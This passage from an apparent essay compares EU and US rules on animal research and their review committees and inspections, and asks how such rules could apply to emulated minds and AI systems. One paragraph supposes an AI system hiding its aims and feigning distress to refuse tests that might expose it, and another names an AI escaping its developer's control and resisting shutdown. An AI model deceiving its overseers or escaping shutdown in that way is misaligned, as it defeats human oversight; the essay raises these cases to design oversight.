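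These rules limit primate research without ending it. The European Commission's *Summary Report on the statistics on the use of animals* (2024) counts 5,784 primates that laboratories used for the first time in 2022, most of them cynomolgus monkeys. Andreas Kreiter's macaque experiments in Bremen are basic research, which Article 8 allows. When the Commission reviewed the Directive in 2017, it proposed no timetable for phasing out primate research, according to Understanding Animal Research's *No changes to EU Directive proposed in European Commission review*.

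### How a government can lift the limits

The safeguard clause, Article 55, lets a member state adopt a "provisional measure" that permits what the Directive otherwise forbids. A laboratory or an ethics committee cannot invoke it. Each kind of exception has different grounds.

| What the state may allow | Grounds | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Monkeys in human medical research or product testing that does not concern a serious condition | scientifically justifiable grounds for believing this is essential | no other species would do |
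| Great apes | action is essential to preserve the species, or because of an unexpected outbreak of a life-threatening or debilitating condition in humans | no other species or method would do, and the purpose is not basic research |
| Severe, long-lasting suffering that nobody can ease | exceptional and scientifically justifiable reasons | the state may exclude primates |

The grounds for using apes are much narrower than the grounds for exceeding the ceiling on suffering. A government does not have to cite an outbreak or a threat to anyone's life to allow the worst suffering in rats, but it would need a stronger reason to let a laboratory take blood from a chimpanzee for an experiment.

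A state that adopts a provisional measure must immediately inform the European Commission and the other member states and give its reasons and evidence. The Commission then has 30 days to put the matter before a committee of member states' representatives. Under that committee procedure, the Commission either authorises the measure for a defined period or requires the state to revoke it. Article 55 sets no maximum for that period and no deadline for the final decision.

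The European Parliament's *Protection of animals used for scientific purposes* (2010), a summary of the law, describes such permission as provisional and subject to Union control. But this control comes after the state has acted, so an animal could suffer severely for weeks and die before the Commission decides that the experiment should not have started.

### Whether any state has used the clause

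Published records provide only a partial answer. The European Commission's *2019 report on the statistics on the use of animals* (2020), which covers 2015 to 2017, states that no great apes are used for science in the European Union.

Cases that exceed the ceiling on suffering are harder to find. Under *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2020/569* (2020), states count these animals as "severe" in their annual statistics, so the totals do not show them separately. Each state must explain such cases in a written commentary that gives the species, the number of animals, the reasons and whether anyone had authorised an exemption beforehand. Austria reported no such procedures in its commentary for 2022. The questionnaire for the states' five-yearly reports covers several other exemptions, including the reuse of animals after severe suffering, but not Article 55.

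It is unclear whether any state used the clause in 2020 and 2021, at the height of the COVID-19 pandemic. No case is well known, and most research on the disease would not have needed it. Developers tested several vaccines on macaques, which Article 8 already allows for a life-threatening disease. A government would have needed the clause only to allow experiments on apes or suffering above the ceiling. COVID-19 was the kind of unexpected outbreak that the exception for apes describes. If European laboratories studied it without using apes, that is some evidence that even a real emergency seldom requires them.

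### The end of American chimpanzee research

In the United States, a funding agency, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), set the decisive limit on chimpanzee experiments. It first asked the Institute of Medicine, then the health arm of the National Academies, whether chimpanzees were still necessary for research. The institute published its answer, *Chimpanzees in Biomedical and Behavioral Research*, in December 2011.

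The institute proposed that a medical experiment on chimpanzees should go ahead only if no other model would work, researchers could not ethically do it on people, and giving it up would significantly slow or prevent important progress against a life-threatening or debilitating condition. Studies of behaviour or comparative genetics had to offer insights that researchers could not get any other way, cause as little pain and distress as possible, and use "acquiescent" animals, such as a chimpanzee that holds out its arm for a needle without staff having to pin it down. The institute also required suitable physical and social surroundings.

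Most of the research then under way was unnecessary by these criteria. The committee could not agree whether chimpanzees were needed to develop a preventive vaccine against hepatitis C, and it warned that a new disease might make them necessary again.

NIH accepted the criteria. In 2013 it announced that it would retire most of its roughly 360 chimpanzees and keep up to 50 for any future research that met the criteria. Over the next two years it received one application to use them, which the applicants withdrew. In November 2015 it decided to retire the remaining animals. By then the government had listed captive chimpanzees as endangered, so invasive research on them required a permit.

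Like Article 55, the reserve of 50 chimpanzees kept an option open for an emergency. NIH could give up the reserve because it could see that demand was low. The decision may still have been a loss, because nobody knows whether more chimpanzee research would have led to a hepatitis C vaccine.

### Beauchamp and DeGrazia's upper limit

In *Principles of Animal Research Ethics* (2020), Tom Beauchamp and David DeGrazia combine harm-benefit weighing with an upper limit on harm. Three of their six principles concern benefit to society. These require that there be no other ethically acceptable way to solve the research problem, that the research offer a net benefit, and that this benefit be valuable enough to justify the harm.

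The other half concern the animals' welfare. Researchers must not cause unnecessary harm. They must meet the animals' basic needs, such as food, rest and company, unless the science requires otherwise and morally justifies it. They also must not make an animal suffer severely for a long time. Beauchamp and DeGrazia allow for an exception to this upper limit in extraordinary cases, where the research is critically important.

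A critic can object that any such limit is arbitrary. Suppose an authority approved an experiment in which 20 monkeys would suffer severely for a week, because it was very likely to save a million people. If the monkeys had to suffer for a month but the experiment would save a hundred million people, the benefit would increase much more than the harm. It seems odd to count benefits up to some point and then ignore them, however large they become.

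One defence of a ceiling is that there is a limit to what anyone may impose on one individual for the sake of others. The monkey gains nothing from the vaccine, and its month of agony is just as long however many patients benefit. This explains why the ceiling should apply to each animal separately. But someone who allows no exceptions has to let a hundred million people die to spare 20 monkeys a month of suffering, which few people would accept.

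A better defence of a firm limit is that reviewers make mistakes. Applicants tend to overstate benefits and often fail to estimate how likely they are, as Jörgensen and colleagues found in Sweden. If a laboratory claims a benefit large enough to justify a month of agony, reviewers should doubt the claim before they approve the experiment. A firm limit protects animals from errors that nobody notices in time. It would also forbid some experiments that were worth the suffering, which is a reason to allow an exception when the evidence is unusually strong.

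An exception to a limit can change who decides and what evidence they need. This makes it different in practice from ordinary weighing with a higher threshold, though the critic could answer that the two are the same. Under the Directive, a laboratory that wants to exceed the limit has to do more than persuade its usual authority that the benefit is large. Its government has to adopt the measure, defend it to the other member states and risk having to revoke it.

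### Consent as a condition

A board that reviews research on people also compares risks with benefits, but a favourable comparison is not enough to approve a study. The Nuremberg Code, which American judges drew up in 1947 at the trial of Nazi doctors, made voluntary consent essential. In the Tuskegee study, American researchers deceived hundreds of Black men with syphilis and withheld treatment for decades. The scandal led to the *Belmont Report* of 1979, whose principles underlie the current US federal rules. These generally require that subjects learn what the experiment involves, agree to it freely, and be able to leave at any time.

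Consent remained a condition even during the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2021 British researchers deliberately infected young adults with the coronavirus to study how the disease begins. The results could have helped millions of people, but the researchers infected only volunteers.

American rules allow some research without consent. A review board can waive consent for a minimal-risk study that would otherwise be impracticable. Since 1996 researchers have also been able to test emergency treatments on patients who cannot consent, such as people in cardiac arrest, but only if the treatment might help those patients themselves and not just future ones. International law is stricter about coercion. Article 7 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids medical or scientific experiments on people without their free consent, and Article 4 does not let states suspend that rule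 even in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation.

An application under the Directive has no place for the subject's decision about whether to take part, because a mouse cannot make one. The Institute of Medicine's rule about acquiescent chimpanzees comes closest to allowing such a decision, since it in effect lets an animal refuse by pulling away. A laboratory could give an emulated mouse a similar choice by letting it leave the test box. This would suit a study of how mice navigate a maze, but not the invented experiment, which depends on shocks the mice cannot escape.

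### Asking an emulated person

An emulated human could understand an experiment and refuse to take part. A committee that only weighed the emulation's suffering against the benefit would treat a person as a laboratory animal. The rules for research on humans are therefore the better model, but they were written for subjects who exist in only one copy and whose minds researchers cannot rewrite.

Suppose an emulated woman would agree to a painful experiment one time in a hundred, depending on her mood and how the researchers phrase the question. If they restore her to the same saved state after each refusal and ask 300 times, they have a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one yes. Each answer might be sincere, but the laboratory would have selected the one it wanted. A review board should require a record of every request and treat a refusal as binding on later attempts. It should also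 reject consent from a copy the laboratory has edited to be more agreeable.

The original woman's consent before the scan is not enough to justify causing her copy pain. An earlier copy's agreement should not bind a later one either, because the later one may have learned something that changes its mind.

Payment and pressure would also need new rules. Boards that review human research worry about offers so attractive that people ignore the risks. A laboratory that runs an emulation can offer it continued existence, and the emulation may take that as a threat to switch it off if it refuses. The board could require the laboratory to guarantee the emulation the same running time whether or not it agrees to take part.

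Letting the subject refuse is harder to justify for an AI system that does not copy a human brain. A system hiding its aims has the most reason to refuse the tests that might expose them. It could claim that a test would feel terrible, and nobody could check. Researchers might ask several separate instances the same question and compare their reasons, since inconsistent answers could be a sign of lying. A blanket right of refusal could still block important safety tests, so a board might allow refusals in general but let independent reviewers override them for particular tests. Overriding an emulated person's refusal would be much harder to defend, because the reviewers would have far stronger grounds for thinking that the person could suffer.

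Some experiments work only if the subject doesn't know their purpose. Psychologists sometimes mislead volunteers when the risk is low, then tell them the truth. This debriefing can relieve distress and lets people object to how the researchers treated them. It does little for an emulation that the laboratory deletes a minute later. If the laboratory instead restores the emulation to an earlier state, the deceived version no longer exists to hear the explanation. A board could therefore allow deception only if the deceived copy will keep running long enough to learn the truth and respond.

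False offers deserve a stricter rule than other deceptions. If a laboratory tests an emulated person or an AI system by promising a reward it never means to give, later subjects have good reason to doubt a genuine promise. That doubt could be harmful if people ever need an AI system's cooperation, for example in admitting that its aims differ from theirs. A board could forbid false offers and still permit a harmless cover story about the purpose of a memory test.

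### An emergency clause for emulations

If a future law gave emulated animals a ceiling like the one in Article 15(2), the backers of the fear experiment might ask the government to lift it because of the danger from AI. The Directive's existing exceptions would not suit their request well. The exception for great apes excludes basic research, which is the only purpose in the Directive that could cover their work on AI. The exception for severe suffering requires only "exceptional and scientifically justifiable reasons", and a frightened government could easily decide that the survival of humanity qualified.

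The trigger for the emergency exception would be the hardest part to draft. In an outbreak, doctors can count patients, identify the virus and watch it spread. An AI catastrophe might begin with no visible sign, or with one that came too late. Requiring a visible disaster might therefore leave no time for an experiment, but if a forecast of danger were enough, the emergency could start today and never end, and every laboratory could use the exception.

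Legislators could list in advance events that independent investigators can confirm. One might be that an AI system keeps running on computers its developer does not control and resists attempts to shut it down. Any list would miss some dangers, so a government should be able to extend it, but not in response to a particular laboratory's application.

The backers would object that research has to happen before any such event to be useful, but they could still do most of it then, because the trigger would control only experiments above the ceiling. They could study fear in emulated mice with weaker shocks and stop every copy that did not recover. They would lose only what they could learn by leaving a copy in severe, prolonged distress without relief, and it is hard to see why controlling AI would depend on that.

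A confirmed event should permit an AI-related experiment only if the laboratory can explain how the result could help with that event in time to matter, and why no gentler method would do. The invented experiment would not qualify, because editing fear in mice would not help anyone shut down a system that had already escaped.

The timing in Article 55 would be too slow for emulations. At 100 times normal speed, the invented experiment would be over in about half an hour. In the 30 days the Commission has to consult its committee, a copy at that speed could live through more than eight years. Permission would therefore have to come before the first run, from a panel that could meet within a day or two. The permission should specify the number of runs and the longest time any copy may spend in distress, measured in the copy's own time.

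Permission should also expire on a fixed date. Unlike an outbreak, which ends when the cases stop, a danger that nobody can observe has no obvious end, so the government should have to produce new evidence for each renewal. Some of that evidence might be secret, because it could reveal how to attack a computer system or build a dangerous one. The law would then have to name outside experts who may see all of it, or other governments could not judge whether the emergency was real.

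The clause should not let a government experiment on emulated people against their will. If an emulation has the mind of a person, Article 7 of the Covenant should apply to it, and states cannot suspend that article in an emergency. The government could still ask for volunteers, as the British researchers did during the pandemic, but each copy would have to be free to leave.

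## Who decides, and how well committees have decided

A mouse cannot refuse an experiment, so its protection depends on the people who review the application. In Europe a public authority decides, usually with advice from a committee. In the United States an Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee (IACUC) decides, and the research institution appoints its members. Reviewers in both systems approve nearly every project, which could mean that the projects are good or that the reviewers are lenient.

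### European authorities and their committees

The Directive lists what a project evaluation must cover but lets each state choose who carries it out. Under Article 59, a state may give such tasks to a body other than a public authority only if that body has the necessary expertise and no conflict of interest. ANIMPACT, a research project that the European Union funded from 2013 to 2016, found that some states evaluate projects nationally, some in regional committees and some inside research institutions, and that several combine these levels.

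Nearly all states want scientists and vets or other welfare specialists on the committee, but they differ on who else should sit there. Some add lawyers, ethicists, experts on alternatives to animals, laypeople or representatives of animal protection groups. Only Denmark has a seat for someone chosen by a patients' association.

ANIMPACT's researchers then interviewed committee members in four countries. Experts dominate the committees in Italy, Britain and apparently Hungary, while Sweden gives laypeople and interest groups a large role. On most of these committees, members were content with the existing mix and saw little reason to copy other countries. One British member expected a representative of an animal protection group to oppose experiments without understanding them, although Swedish committees routinely include such representatives. None of the members had received special training,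 and most did not know why they had been recruited. The members' contentment is weak evidence that the committees are well composed, since most presumably know only one system.

Committees inside a research institution can easily talk to applicants. In Britain they often invite applicants to their meetings, and one member recalled a licence with so many optional steps that it made sense only once the applicant explained it. More distant committees usually send written questions, which delays the application. But an Italian committee member thought two scientists at the same university would find it very hard to be honest about each other's work.

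The researchers also described four invented projects to committee members in six countries. In one, genetically modified mice would suffer severely for a drug with limited effect on a fatal disease. In another, dogs would undergo mild procedures and then go to new homes. According to the preliminary results, members in different countries raised much the same issues. Most wanted more information before deciding, so the exercise could not show whether they would have reached the same decisions.

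### Who sits on an American committee

An IACUC needs only three members under the Animal Welfare Act and five under the Public Health Service's policy. A member personally involved in a project may answer questions about it but not vote on it, though colleagues of that member who sit on the committee usually may vote.

| Rules | Who decides | Required members | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Directive | competent authority | no fixed list, but the evaluation must draw on scientific, veterinary and animal care expertise | no fixed number, but the evaluation must be impartial |
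| US Animal Welfare Act | IACUC | a chair, a vet and a person from outside the institution | at least one, who must not experiment on animals |
| US Public Health Service policy | IACUC | five people, including a vet, an animal researcher, a non-scientist and an outsider | at least one, who may also be the non-scientist |

Hansen, Goodman and Chandna (2012), in *Analysis of Animal Research Ethics Committee Membership at American Institutions*, requested committee membership lists from the 25 institutions that received the most money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in 2010. At the 21 with usable lists, committees had 23 members on average. Two-thirds of the members were animal researchers, 15 per cent were vets, 10 per cent were from outside the institution and 8 per cent were non-scientists from inside it. Animal researchers also chaired 93 per cent of the committees. Two of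 the three authors worked for PETA, which campaigns against animal experiments, but the figures come from documents the institutions had filed with NIH.

These committees decide by majority vote. On an average committee, the 15 animal researchers could approve a project even if everyone else objected. Hansen and colleagues think this favours approval, but they cannot show this from their figures because they did not compare the decisions of committees with different memberships.

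Other countries reserve more seats for outsiders. According to Hansen and colleagues, laypeople and animal welfare experts from outside the institution must make up half of a Swedish committee and a third of an Australian one. In Sweden, local political parties and animal welfare organisations choose the lay members, according to Ormandy and colleagues' *Animal Research, Accountability, Openness and Public Engagement* (2019). This prevents a university from picking outsiders who will not cause trouble. The report describes a meeting of 11 experts from seven countries who wanted more community members on committees, though one cautioned that a range of views matters more than a larger number of people.

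### What members talk about

A seat on a committee does not guarantee influence over its decisions. In *How animal ethics committees make decisions*, Aoife Milford and four colleagues reviewed 12 studies of committees, published between 2012 and 2024. In one study of 87 discussions at ten American committees, scientists made most of the comments, although vets and chairs spoke more per person. In a Swedish study of 74 members, some felt excluded because they lacked knowledge or seemed emotional, and the lay members who represented animals had the worst experience.

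Adding laypeople also doesn't necessarily add sympathy for the animals. In the same Swedish study, members generally felt more empathy for the animals than for the patients who might benefit, but laypeople nominated by political parties felt more empathy for the patients. Researchers were more likely than other members to believe that a benefit to humans justifies animal testing.

Seven of the 12 studies relied on members' own reports, and the other five on documents or transcripts. The two kinds of evidence often conflict. In one survey, members said they searched thoroughly for alternatives to animals, but the applications, decisions and transcripts in other studies showed only sporadic discussion of alternatives. Committees gave most attention to refinement and least to replacement. They discussed harms more often than benefits, and some members were instructed to set aside a project's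 social value and concentrate on reducing harm.

In one American study, committee members also admitted that they examined the science less closely when they trusted the applicants' expertise. Most projects already have funding by the time a committee sees them, which makes refusal harder. However, the evidence comes from few places. Half of the 12 studies are American, four of those have the same first author, and three of the five with European participants are Swedish.

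### When a second committee reads the same protocol

In 1989 Rebecca Dresser gave 32 American committees four invented protocols to review. The committees generally agreed on the need to reduce pain and distress, but agreed less about how to assess whether the use of animals was justified, according to Varga (2013) in *Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process*.

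A later experiment, *Reliability of protocol reviews for animal research* (Plous and Herzog, 2001), used real protocols from a random sample of 50 IACUCs. Each committee submitted three protocols on animal behaviour that it had recently reviewed, and another committee reviewed them again. The second decisions had no statistical relation to the first. In most cases where one committee turned a protocol down, the other approved it.

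The committees' high approval rate may make this result weak evidence that a project's fate depends on chance. Hansen and colleagues report that the committees had approved 98 per cent of their own protocols. If that figure covers the 150 protocols in the experiment, the first committees had refused about three. With so few refusals, the two sets of decisions could hardly have shown a clear relation, however careful the second committees were.

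More worryingly, the reviewers found 61 per cent of the protocols hard to understand, poorly designed or unconvincing about the type and number of animals. They also considered 31 per cent to be of little or no value, according to *The institutional review board is an impediment to human research* (Rice, 2011), an opinion article by a doctor who prefers to study humans. Committees rated their own institution's protocols much more favourably than outside reviewers did.

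That gap may reflect favouritism, or the home committee may have known more, because its members could have spoken to the applicant or seen earlier work from the same laboratory. The British member who understood a complicated licence only after the applicant explained it would have rated it differently from the written application alone. Researchers could test these explanations by repeating the experiment and giving the second committee a full record of the home committee's questions and the applicant's answers. If the gap remained, favouritism would be the likelier cause.

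According to Varga, the individual reviewers in the experiment disagreed significantly on every aspect of the protocols except how much pain the animals would feel, for which they had detailed criteria. This suggests that written criteria help committees treat similar projects alike, although agreement doesn't make a judgement correct.

Inconsistency between committees would matter more for emulations than for animals, because a company could send a saved mouse emulation to a country with a more lenient committee within minutes, while a university can't easily ship its monkeys abroad. If each committee had a 30 per cent chance of approving a bad experiment, and their decisions were independent, a laboratory that could try five committees would have an 83 per cent chance of at least one approval. A law on emulations would therefore need a shared register of refusals and a rule requiring applicants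 to disclose them.

### What a high approval rate shows

Refusals are clearly rare. Azilagbetor, Shaw and Elger (2024), in *Animal Research Regulation*, cite figures in which several European countries, including Britain, France, Germany, Spain, Poland and Denmark, rejected no applications. This can't be true of every year, since the authority in Bremen, Germany, refused Andreas Kreiter's macaque research in both 2008 and 2023.

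Azilagbetor and colleagues accept that there may be good reasons for this. Researchers know the rules and seldom submit a project that plainly breaks them. In Switzerland they must do their own harm-benefit analysis before applying. Funders have usually rejected the weakest proposals already, and welfare officers may have improved the rest. Committees also ask for changes instead of refusing. Varga reports that between 1989 and 2000 Swedish committees required changes to 18.1 per cent of applications before approving them, and that most of these changes were refinements.

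Two different systems could have about the same approval rate. Suppose researchers draft 100 projects, 20 of them bad. In one country, vets and colleagues persuade researchers to drop ten of the bad projects and help them repair another eight. The committee refuses the last two, so it approves 88 of 90 applications. In another country, nobody gives advice, and the committee refuses only two applications, both for missing forms, so it approves 98 of 100. Both committees approve about 98 per cent of applications, but only the first country has dealt with all 20 bad projects.

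Researchers could tell such systems apart by following projects from the first draft and recording which ones changed, who asked for the changes, and which ones the applicants abandoned. They could also send committees applications with deliberate faults, such as a severe procedure labelled as moderate or a study with no control group, and count how many faults the members catch. Or they could compare the decisions of committees that differ mainly in how many outsiders they have.

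The Swedish changes suggest that committees reduce suffering, but the evidence that review is lax is stronger for scientific quality. More than half of the Swiss applications that Vogt and colleagues examined described no measure against bias, which suggests that earlier advice had not repaired weak designs. In the United States, federal audits cited by Hansen and colleagues found that committees often approved protocols that fell short of federal standards.

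Azilagbetor and colleagues also worry about what they call "modify for approval", in which a committee keeps asking for changes until the harm looks small enough, although the benefit was low from the start. This can be acceptable, because a small benefit may justify a harm that really has become small. The worry is reasonable if the committee never examined the benefit, or if the changes that spared the animals also made the study less informative.

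Review boards for research on humans approve almost everything too. Azilagbetor and colleagues think high approval is a bigger problem for animals, because people can decline to take part in an approved study. They propose a public register in which committees explain every decision, including refusals, and link each refused project to any later version. The register would omit names and delay publishing details to protect researchers. It would provide some of the missing evidence, but would not show how many bad ideas researchers dropped before applying.

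### A company that reviewed its own brain research

Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, first ran its monkey experiments at the University of California, Davis. UC Davis said in a statement that its IACUC reviewed the protocols, received reports of incidents, and ordered training and changes when needed. Neuralink's agreement with the university ended in 2020, and the company moved its animal research to its own site in Fremont.

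The university's review had not prevented serious complications. In February 2022 Neuralink acknowledged killing eight monkeys (Fortune, 2022). It had planned two of the deaths to get autopsy data. Vets recommended killing the other six after problems that included four infections linked to the implant and a bad reaction to surgical glue. The company denied that any of the animals had suffered extremely.

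In 2023 Reuters reported on an internal document about Neuralink's committee. According to Business Insider, 19 of the committee's 22 members in late 2022 were Neuralink employees. This was legal, because the Animal Welfare Act requires only one outsider. The proportion of outsiders, at most 14 per cent, was not unusual, since the average was 10 per cent at the institutions Hansen and colleagues studied.

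Neuralink's staff typically receive shares in the company, so employees on this committee who held up an experiment could reduce the value of their own savings. Miguel Nicolelis, a longtime brain-implant researcher at Duke University, told Reuters that this was "an obvious conflict of interest". A professor may hesitate to criticise a colleague, but doesn't usually lose money when a committee turns down that colleague's experiment.

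NIH has a stricter rule for research it funds. Committee members who receive income or stock from a research sponsor may not review or vote on that sponsor's animal experiments, Atoll Times reports. The rule would have excluded most of Neuralink's committee, but it did not apply because Neuralink took no NIH funding. According to the same report, Musk wanted to avoid public oversight.

It is unclear whether any animals were harmed because of who sat on the committee. Fortune (2022) summarised a Reuters report that employees had complained of rushed tests and unnecessary suffering, and that the inspector general of the Department of Agriculture was investigating possible violations of the Animal Welfare Act. In July 2023 the agriculture secretary told a member of Congress that the department's inspectors had found no violations except a 2019 incident already on record. But a company can comply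 with the Act without weighing harm against benefit, so we can't tell from the inspections whether a more independent committee would have refused some of the tests.

Moving the work also made it harder for outsiders to see. The Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine, which opposes animal experiments, sued UC Davis for records of the research under California's public records law, which covers a public university but not a private company. An emulation start-up that reviewed its own experiments would be equally closed to outsiders. In a firm of 20 people, nearly everyone on the committee would also own shares and work with the applicant every day.

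### Committees for artificial minds

In a 2019 essay in the magazine Aeon, John Basl and Eric Schwitzgebel argued that long before AI systems resemble human minds, they might deserve the kind of protection that mice receive. They proposed oversight committees modelled on those for animal care and stem-cell research. AI designers, scientists who study consciousness, ethicists and interested members of the public would weigh a project's ethical risks against its benefits. Basl and Schwitzgebel expected such committees to approve all AI research of the time, because most mainstream theories of consciousness implied that none of it was creating conscious systems.

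No law requires such a review, and it is unclear whether any emulation laboratory or AI developer had a committee of this kind by late 2026. Anthropic, which develops Claude, published a welfare assessment of one of its models in May 2025, and an outside organisation, Eleos AI Research, contributed to it. But the assessment examined a model the company had already trained, and it gave outsiders no power to refuse an experiment.

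Setting up committees early would let members learn the subject before a difficult case arrives. But they would also spend years reviewing applications they could safely approve, and out of habit they might approve one that deserved refusal. Airport screeners have a similar problem because they almost never see a real weapon, so their employers insert fake ones into the scans. An authority could likewise send a committee an occasional fake application with a serious fault and publish how often members noticed it.

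Independent members may be hard to find. Few people understand brain emulation well enough to judge whether an edit will leave an emulated mouse permanently afraid, and many of them probably work for the companies that would apply for approval. The NIH rule on income and stock would exclude people with a financial interest, but not people whose only conflict is a belief that emulation is humanity's best chance of controlling AI.

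Such beliefs could matter more than money when very large stakes are the main argument for an experiment. People who think that emulation may save the world are more likely to enter the field, so they would make up a larger share of a committee of specialists than of the public. They could easily accept the one-in-a-million claim in the invented experiment without noticing that others would question it. Excluding everyone with strong views would leave few people who knew the subject. Opponents can be biased too, and the court in Bremen feared that one of the authority's experts was.

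A better solution is to balance the committee and separate its tasks. Specialists could explain what the edit does to a mouse's brain, while people with no stake in emulation, including some who doubt its value, judge the claimed benefit. For a severe experiment, the law could require approval from a majority of the independent members as well as a majority of the whole committee. The independent members should include laypeople, but laypeople shouldn't be the only safeguard, because someone who sympathises more with patients than with animals might be especially moved by the prospect of saving eight billion people.

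### Chomanski's objection

Chomanski doubts that review boards would protect emulations, which he calls "sims". People with access to the computer could erase a sim, alter its mind or copy it without its knowledge, so its welfare would depend almost entirely on them. He thinks whether it is right to create a sim depends on whether those people are likely to abuse this power. He assumes that most people, including regulators and committee members, are mainly self-interested, so a law that only transfers the power to other people would not solve the problem.

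Chomanski finds little reassurance in the record of existing institutions. One critic thinks review boards for human research do badly at their own stated aims, and other scholars find no workable criteria for judging how well the boards do. The Animal Welfare Act excludes the most common laboratory animals. Some scholars say it is also weakly enforced, and one argues that it leaves animals worse off. Sandberg has suggested that emulated people should own the hardware they run on, and that encryption or tamper-resistant machines could help protect them. Chomanski replies that somebody would still have to enforce these protections.

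Committees have a weak record overall. They are poor at deciding whether an experiment is worthwhile but better at making it less painful. Swedish committees demanded changes, mostly refinements, in nearly a fifth of applications. A committee could prevent a great deal of suffering just by making laboratories stop frightened copies of an emulated mind early. If nobody can measure how well review boards work, that is also a reason to be unsure that something else would work better.

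### Hiring a protector

Chomanski proposes making protection profitable. Emulated people could work, earn money and pay a company to guard them. If the company did this poorly, they could switch to a rival, and rivals would look for badly treated emulations because each would be a potential customer. Protection companies might find secret laboratories by monitoring electricity use. Emulated people could also choose their citizenship, so that governments would compete to protect them in return for taxes.

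Competition helps whoever chooses. If laboratories could choose their reviewers, as a company in effect does when it appoints its own IACUC, reviewers would have a reason to be lenient. Chomanski improves on this by letting the emulated person choose. The proposal would suit someone who has a job, legal rights and a way to contact the outside world.

The subject of an experiment may have none of these. A laboratory could run a copy for only two days, give it no income and control every message it receives. The laboratory could also edit the copy to remove its desire for protection, or restore it to a state from before it signed the contract. Chomanski suggests a partial remedy for cases where the emulation would be the same person as the original. That person could sign a contract before the scan, so that the protection company would already be in place when the first copy woke. The contract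 would have to cover every copy and prevent the laboratory from running any of them without the company's knowledge.

Chomanski acknowledges that none of this would help a mouse, because a mouse can't sign a contract. He suggests letting people sue on behalf of emulated animals and keep part of any damages. Campaigners and investors would then have a reason to look for abuse, and the threat of a lawsuit might deter it.

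But someone who earns money from each abused emulation benefits from abuse. Chomanski hopes that laboratories' liability insurers would help limit this temptation. An insurer that had to pay damages would have good reason to act as a review board, examining experiments beforehand and demanding safer methods. However, it would pay only for abuse that somebody discovers, so it would gain as much from secrecy as from gentle treatment.

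A lawsuit also requires a rule that the laboratory has broken. A court could award damages for frightening 10,000 emulated mice only if a legislature or an earlier court had decided that their fear counts and how much of it a laboratory may cause. Review committees have to answer the same questions, and a lawsuit would leave them to a judge instead. In the invented case, the laboratory would also argue that it was trying to prevent a catastrophe, and the judge would need the same independent experts as a committee to assess that claim.

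Lawsuits could still strengthen advance review. If a committee approved at most 30 seconds of the tone and the laboratory played it for five minutes, an outside group could sue over the extra time without having to settle how much a mouse's fear matters. The case would come too late to help the mice, because the laboratory would have deleted the copies before anyone complained. The log of the runs might be the only evidence left, so the laboratory should have to store it where its own staff can't alter it.

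## Checks after approval

An authority approves the fear study as a plan, and what the mice go through depends on how the laboratory carries it out. Staff may use a stronger shock than they described or fail to notice that an animal is ill. To check this, European law relies on inspectors, an advisory body inside the laboratory, published summaries and, for some projects, an official assessment at the end. American law relies mainly on inspectors and on the committee that approved the protocol.

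### Inspections in Europe

European Union law requires authorities to inspect at least a third of laboratories each year, and every establishment that breeds, supplies or uses primates at least once a year. Under Article 34 of the Directive, authorities adjust the frequency to the risk, which they judge by the number and species of animals, the kinds of project, the laboratory's compliance record and any information that suggests a breach. They must make "an appropriate proportion" of visits without warning, but the article sets no figure.

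Laboratories must record how many animals of each species they acquire and use, and how many die, with the cause if they know it. They keep these records for at least five years. Every dog, cat and primate also has its own history file listing the projects it has been through, while mice are recorded only as part of a total.

Between visits, the laboratory's own animal-welfare body advises staff, follows the progress and outcomes of projects, and helps staff put advances in the 3Rs into practice. The laboratory must record the advice and what it decided to do about it, and show these records to the authority on request. Only the authority can withdraw an authorisation, and Article 44 allows but does not require it to do so. If it does, the animals' welfare must not suffer, so the laboratory still has to look after them.

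The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2020) reviewed how states had applied these rules. According to the European Parliament's summary, 18 states carried out enough inspections every year, nine fell short in some years and one fell short in all five. The test compared all inspections, including those of breeders and suppliers, with the number of laboratories, so a state could pass even if it inspected fewer than a third of its laboratories.

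About 40 per cent of inspections were unannounced, but five states reported none. Research Professional News names them as Czechia, Cyprus, Malta, Poland and Portugal. It later reported the Czech government's reply that the rules were impossible to implement. Inspectors who announce a visit can still find cages that are too small, but they are much less likely to discover that nobody checks the animals at weekends.

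Almost every state reported breaches found by inspectors between 2018 and 2022, according to the Swedish campaign group Project 1882, and unsuitable enclosures were a frequent problem in Sweden. Such reports don't show how many breaches the inspectors missed.

### Enforcement in the United States

The Department of Agriculture must inspect each American research facility covered by the Animal Welfare Act at least once a year. The facility's IACUC inspects the animal rooms every six months and can suspend an experiment that departs from its protocol. The Act does not require a published summary of each project or an assessment of what the project achieved.

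The department's internal auditor has repeatedly criticised this system. The USDA Office of Inspector General's *Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service Oversight of Research Facilities* (2014) found that some inspectors and IACUCs did not always monitor experiments adequately, which left the department less sure that laboratories followed their protocols and treated animals humanely. The inspection agency accepted all the recommendations. In the same audit, the office counted at least 500 inspections of 107 research facilities that had housed no animals for years, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *USDA's Animal Care Unit Inspects Buildings that Have No Animals*.

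In February 2019 the agency began only partially inspecting some laboratories, without announcing the change. Researchers at Harvard's Animal Law & Policy Clinic discovered it through a public records request, according to The Scientist's *USDA Only Carries Out Partial Inspections of Some Animal Labs*. The clinic's director argued that partial inspections could violate the Act.

More recent evidence concerns dog breeders, whom the same agency inspects. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight and Enforcement of the Animal Welfare Act* (2025) describes an inspector general's report that found the agency did not consistently document breeders' violations or impose meaningful penalties, partly because it lacked staff. Laboratories may fare better, but the staff shortage probably affects their inspections too.

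### Summaries and retrospective assessment

In Europe, anyone can read the summary for non-specialists that accompanies an application. Under Article 43, it must give the project's aims, the predicted harm and benefits, the number and types of animals, and how the project complies with the 3Rs. It leaves out the names of the laboratory and its staff. This protects researchers from harassment but also prevents readers of a published paper from finding out what its authors had promised.

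Retrospective assessment is the only official check on those promises. After a project ends, the authority uses the laboratory's documentation to evaluate whether the project achieved its objectives, how many animals it used and how severely they suffered, and to look for lessons about the 3Rs. Article 39 makes this assessment compulsory for all projects that use primates or involve severe procedures, including any that exceed the ceiling on suffering. For other projects, the authority decides at approval whether to require one, and states may exempt projects that involve only mild or non-recovery procedures. A version of the fear study with a few weak shocks might therefore never be assessed this way.

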